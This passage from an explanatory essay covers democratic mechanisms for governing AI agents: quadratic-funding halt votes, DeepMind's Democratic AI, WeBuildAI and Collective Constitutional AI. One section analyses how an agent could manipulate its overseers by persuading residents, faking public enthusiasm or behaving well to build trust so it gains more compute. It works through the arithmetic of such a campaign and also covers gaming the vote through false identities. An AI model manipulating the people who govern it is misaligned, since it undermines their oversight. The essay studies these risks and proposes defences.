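In the paper's example, five supporters pay 4 credits each and one objector pays 36. The supporters count as (2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2)² = 100 and the objector as 6² = 36. Net support is 64, even though the objector pays more than all the supporters together.

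Suppose H is 80, k_start is 50 and k_halt is 20. The agent starts because net support is 64. Each point of net support releases 10 hours of computing, which would give the agent 640 hours, but a ceiling limits it to 500. In the next period, a second objector pays 4, so the halt side counts as (6 + 2)² = 64 and net support falls to 36. The agent keeps running, with 360 hours, although 36 would not have been enough to start it. When a third objector pays 4, the halt side reaches 100 and the agent stops. The gap between the two thresholds prevents small changes in opinion from switching the agent on and off.

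People can exploit the same formula by using false identities. If the original objector splits the 36 credits among four false identities, each spending 9, they count as (3 + 3 + 3 + 3)² = 144. Net support is now −44, so one person has stopped an agent that five people wanted. Splitting credits equally among k identities multiplies their weight by k, and supporters can do this too.

Chandra and colleagues assume that a separate system has already verified that each participant is a different person. But the objector could also give 9 credits to each of three neighbours. The halt side would again count as 144, and an identity check wouldn't catch this because all four are real people. The model also relies on outside safeguards to prevent this kind of collusion.

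The attack may even be free, because everyone gets their credits back if the agent doesn't run, and those who paid early can earn a bonus. If the agent does run, the model spends the objectors' credits along with the supporters', so people who expect to be harmed help pay for the agent they opposed. Only people who paid to object can receive compensation from the deposit, which leaves out anyone who couldn't spare the credits or didn't foresee the harm.

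Quadratic funding also reduces the influence of wealth without removing it, as the paper acknowledges. Ten people who pay 1 credit each together count as 100, while ten who pay 9 each count as 900. The minimum level of support doesn't guarantee broad support either. One rich supporter who pays 80 credits counts as 80, which is enough to meet the minimum in this example. Requiring a minimum number of supporters would prevent that, and giving everyone the same number of free credits would reduce the advantage of the rich.

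The main theorem shows that broad support can outweigh concentrated wealth, but it assumes that participants know how much the agent matters to one another and that each side coordinates well. In practice, an objector might keep her credits and hope that her neighbours spend theirs.

### When the agent can influence the vote

An AI agent, unlike a proposed bridge, might campaign for residents' support. Chandra and colleagues consider this the central open problem in their model. An agent could persuade residents directly, create the appearance of public enthusiasm, or behave especially well while it builds trust. Residents would then give it more computing power because of opinions it had shaped.

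Under quadratic funding, persuading many people slightly raises more support than persuading one person strongly. If the grid agent wins over three more residents who pay 4 credits each, the support side grows from 100 to (8 × 2)² = 256. If it instead persuades one existing supporter to pay the extra 12 credits, the support side grows only to (4 × 2 + 4)² = 144.

The paper suggests some partial defences. Compensation depends on verified outcomes, not on how people feel about the agent. The people who operate the agent should be separate from those who govern it. A vote to halt the agent should lead to a pause and a review, because a hostile campaign could manipulate an instant off switch.

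These defences depend partly on a trustworthy judge. A chip can record how much computing an agent used, but not whether the agent hurt anyone. To establish harm, the model relies on an audit or a court-like process whose findings can be challenged. It therefore works best for questions with checkable answers, such as whether the grid kept running.

The model excludes irreversible harm because a vote may come too late to prevent it. If the grid agent spoils the food in residents' freezers, the deposit can pay for it and the residents can stop the agent next month, but neither remedy helps someone whose ventilator loses power. In such cases, the safety limits have to take priority over any vote. Even within the intended uses, an agent may do something that nobody can undo before the period ends.

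It also needs a clear group of affected people and an agent whose influence grows with its computing power. It suits electricity grids and shared scientific computers well, but not general chatbots, which affect almost anyone. It would also do little for the clinics, because the booking agent could put patients in the wrong order with very little computing power.

A company has little reason to give outsiders a way to stop its product. Chandra and colleagues therefore expect that a regulator would require the scheme or a cooperative would choose it, though a laboratory could use a reduced version internally. To attract companies, the scheme would cap a deployer's liability at its deposit as long as the deployer follows the rules. This could leave victims worse off. If the deposit is $100,000 and the agent does $1 million of damage, the victims lose at least $900,000, even if they voted against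 the agent.

### Voting on how to divide money

Experiments on giving people a say predate today's AI agents. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained an AI system at DeepMind to design a rule for sharing money that players would vote for. In each round of their game, one of four players received 10 coins and the other three each received the same amount, between 2 and 10 coins. Each player chose how much to put into a common pool. The pool then grew by 60%, and a rule divided it among the players.

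Suppose the rich player contributes 5 of her 10 coins and each of the others contributes both of his 2 coins. The pool grows from 11 coins to 17.6. Three standard rules divide it as follows:

| Rule | Rich player gets back | Each other player gets back |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| In proportion to coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| In proportion to the fraction of one's own coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

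Under the last rule, the rich player puts in 5 coins and gets back only 2.5, so she has a reason to stop contributing. If she stops, everyone has a smaller pool to share.

The researchers first built simulated players that imitated how people played and voted. The AI system searched for a rule that would win these players' votes, and real players then tried it against each alternative. The AI's rule won 66.2% of votes against equal shares, 60.8% against payment in proportion to the coins contributed, and 54.5% against payment in proportion to the fraction of a player's coins contributed. When inequality was greatest, it won only 47.4% against that last rule, a result that could easily be due to chance. It also won 63.3% of votes against people who had trained for about an hour to divide the money.

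The winning rule rewarded poorer players for contributing a large share of their coins, but returned almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half of theirs.

The vote itself was well designed. If three of the four players chose a rule, the group had a 75% chance of playing its final rounds under that rule. Nobody could gain by voting against their real preference, and a lone dissenter still had a 25% chance of getting the other rule, compared with no chance under an ordinary majority vote.

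The experiment also shows when a majority has reason to restrain itself. The researchers trained another AI-designed rule on simulated players who cared only about their own earnings. This rule gave most of the pool to the three poorer players. The rich player soon stopped contributing, and the group earned less. Players preferred the rule trained on human behaviour, by 57.2% to 42.8%. The majority needed the rich player's coins, but patients with suspected cancer have nothing similar to withhold from patients with rashes.

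Koster and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favour majorities over minorities, and suggest building protections into the AI's objective. They also reject an AI government that makes policy without people. Players in their study chose between two rules but couldn't propose their own.

### Building a charity's allocation rule

Stakeholders of 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity, had more influence over the rule itself. The charity's staff decide which organisations receive surplus food from shops and canteens. *WeBuildAI*, by Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, describes a 2019 project in which staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations built an algorithm to help with these decisions.

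Participants chose between pairs of possible recipients, such as one in a poor area half an hour away and one in a richer area nearby. Software built a model of each person's choices. Many participants also wrote their own scoring rules, and those who completed the process chose whichever represented them better, the rules or the software's model. This produced 23 models to vote on each donation.

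The models voted using the *Borda rule*, which gives each option points based on its place in a ranking. With three options, first place gets 2 points, second place 1 and third place none. Participants thought some groups should have more influence than others. On average, they suggested giving staff 46% of the votes, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%.

Suppose the staff rank food pantry A first, B second and C third, while everyone else ranks B first, C second and A third. The staff hold 46 of the 100 votes, so A gets 46 × 2 = 92 points, while B gets 46 × 1 + 54 × 2 = 154 and wins. The staff therefore can't impose a favourite that everyone else ranks last. But only three staff members shared the 46 votes, so each had about five times as much influence as a representative of a recipient organisation.

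Lee and colleagues ran the finished algorithm on 1,760 past donations. Its allocations scored 42 on a scale of inequality from 0 to 100, compared with 68 for the staff's actual decisions. The median poverty rate in recipients' neighbourhoods rose from 18.3% to 21.6%, while the median trip still fell from 6.15 miles to 5.5. The results are promising, but they come from a simulation in which no volunteer had to accept a trip.

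Participation also showed staff that some volunteers cared as much about the recipients' needs as about short journeys. Staff had assumed that short journeys mattered most to volunteers. One staff member suggested that the charity had mainly heard from those who complained.

The people who eat the donated food had no vote. Employees of recipient organisations spoke for them because, the researchers explained, these clients knew little about how donations arrived and the charity lacked their contact details. Almost all the participants were white, and eight of the 23 left before the year-long project ended. A human dispatcher also made the final decision. Most participants welcomed this because a person might know something the algorithm didn't, but it meant that staff could overrule the collective choice.

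### A constitution from the public

Public input can also shape the model inside an agent. Some developers train models with a *constitution*, a written list of principles for how they should respond. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 1,002 American adults to propose principles and vote on one another's proposals. The participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. After removing duplicates and unsuitable entries, the researchers kept 275 statements.

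To protect minorities, the researchers didn't simply pick the most popular statements. Software sorted participants into two groups with similar voting patterns, and each statement's score was

score = (share of group 1 that agrees) × (share of group 2 that agrees)

The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 different ideas, as many as in Anthropic's own constitution, which put the cut-off at about 0.72. Suppose one group is twice as large as the other. If everyone in the larger group and 60% of the smaller group support a statement, it has 87% support overall but scores 0.60 and fails. A statement with 86% support in each group scores 0.74 and passes.

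This protects only minorities that form their own voting group. If 2% of each group is blind and only blind people oppose a statement, the statement still scores 0.96. The participants nevertheless gave disabled people more attention in their principles than Anthropic did in its own.

Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's principles and an otherwise identical one on Anthropic's. The first model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test and did about as well at language and mathematics. However, its answers were slightly less representative of every American political group, probably because it more often declined to give an opinion.

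The researchers still made important choices. They excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI and left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. They also removed a proposal that AI should report illegal activity, because a chatbot couldn't do so. An agent with an email account could, so a similar exercise today would have to consider that proposal.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) adds that the process offers no formal guarantees, and proposes treating the choice of principles like an election with several winners. Suppose a constitution has room for ten principles, 60% of people support one set of ten, and the other 40% support a different ten. Choosing the most popular principles gives the majority all ten. A proportional rule would choose six from the majority's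 set and four from the minority's. If the two sides formed separate voting groups, the score used by Huang and colleagues would reject all twenty.

Each of these methods has a drawback. A proportional rule could give a model contradictory instructions, while a rule based on consensus leaves the most disputed questions to the developer. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) warns that training one model on everyone's combined preferences can erase minority views, and suggests adapting answers to different users. That may work for a chatbot's tone, but the clinics can't use a different queue for each patient.

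### Public forums on AI agents

Newer projects give participants more information before asking for their views. In a *deliberative poll*, organisers brief a representative sample of the public on the options and their drawbacks, and participants discuss them before answering. CDDRL's *Science and Technology*, a Stanford University page, reports that an earlier forum on chatbots, held with Meta, involved 1,545 people in four countries.

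Stanford has since extended the method to AI agents. *People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes the project as the first industry-wide forum of this kind. The project's partners include Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, DoorDash, Oracle and PayPal, according to *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* from the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which also worked on the public constitution. The forum's questions include how much freedom agents should have and how to balance convenience against privacy and oversight.

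Governments can use the same method. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll on Colorado's law about automated decisions. The poll involved 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, and the organisers compared their views with those of control groups.

Small samples limit what such a poll can show. Even if the 52 Coloradans were a random sample, their answers would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, and the sample would have a 7% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 5% of the population. Organisers can invite extra members of the groups most at risk and adjust the overall totals to match the population.

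Low turnout causes a different problem when anyone may take part, because those who do tend to have more time or stronger opinions. Organisers can reduce this by choosing people at random and paying them. They should be careful about treating silence as consent, since *Power to the People?* (2022) points out that abstaining can be a form of participation. In *Resourced Authority*, low turnout among supporters stops the agent. That is sensible if stopping is safe, but patients might suffer if the town's booking system stopped because few people had voted.

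A single round of public input can also become outdated. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes that citizens keep revising a model's principles, though it presents its process as a starting point for discussion.

The most serious objection is that people can give good advice and see nothing change. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, finds that leading developers have explored democratic input but don't seem to have meaningfully adopted it. *The Right to AI* (2025) warns that people may tire of taking part if repeated consultation produces no results. A company could address this by promising in advance to adopt any proposal with, say, 70% support or to explain publicly why it won't.

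### Advice, votes, vetoes and ownership

*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) argues that people use "participation" for very different practices, with no shared principles to tell them apart. The main differences concern power:

| Power | What patients could do about the waiting rule | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Recommend how fast urgency should rise | The city can ignore them |
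| Vote | Choose between the options | A majority can shift risk to a minority |
| Veto | Block a new rule | People who benefit from the old rule can keep it |
| Ownership | Hire and replace whoever runs the system | Non-members have no say |

The public constitution was advisory, because Anthropic remained free to train its products on other principles. The players in the DeepMind game had a vote. The halt side in *Resourced Authority* works like a collective veto, although people have to pay to use it.

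A veto is most useful before harm occurs. *Designing for Proactive Accountability* (Katzman, Green and Dillahunt, 2026) draws lessons from Detroit's food sovereignty movement and argues that top-down rules often leave marginalised communities with little power until they have been harmed. A veto would let such a community refuse a system at the start.

But giving everyone a veto makes rules hard to change. If each of the 160 applicants for appointments has a 1% chance of objecting to a new rule, the chance that nobody objects is only about 20%. The city could instead require 20 objections to block a rule, or give a veto only to people the rule could seriously harm. A veto also favours whatever rule already exists. If the city now serves whoever clicks first, residents with fast agents could use a veto to keep that rule.

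Voting makes change easier, and the city can limit the harm a majority may do. Clinicians could first rule out any option that makes urgent patients wait dangerously long, and all residents could then vote on the rest. Residents who don't yet know whether they will need a skin specialist have more reason to protect urgent cases than current patients with rashes do.

Ownership gives people the most control because they can change the system's aims, budget and operator as well as its rules. It works best when the owners are also the people affected, as in a farming cooperative that runs its own purchasing agent. Giving each member one vote spreads control more evenly than allocating votes by shares, which would let a member with 51% control the agent. Even a well-run cooperative may gain by shifting burdens to outsiders. If the 160 applicants owned the booking system, they would have little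 reason to make room for the 40 residents without a family doctor.
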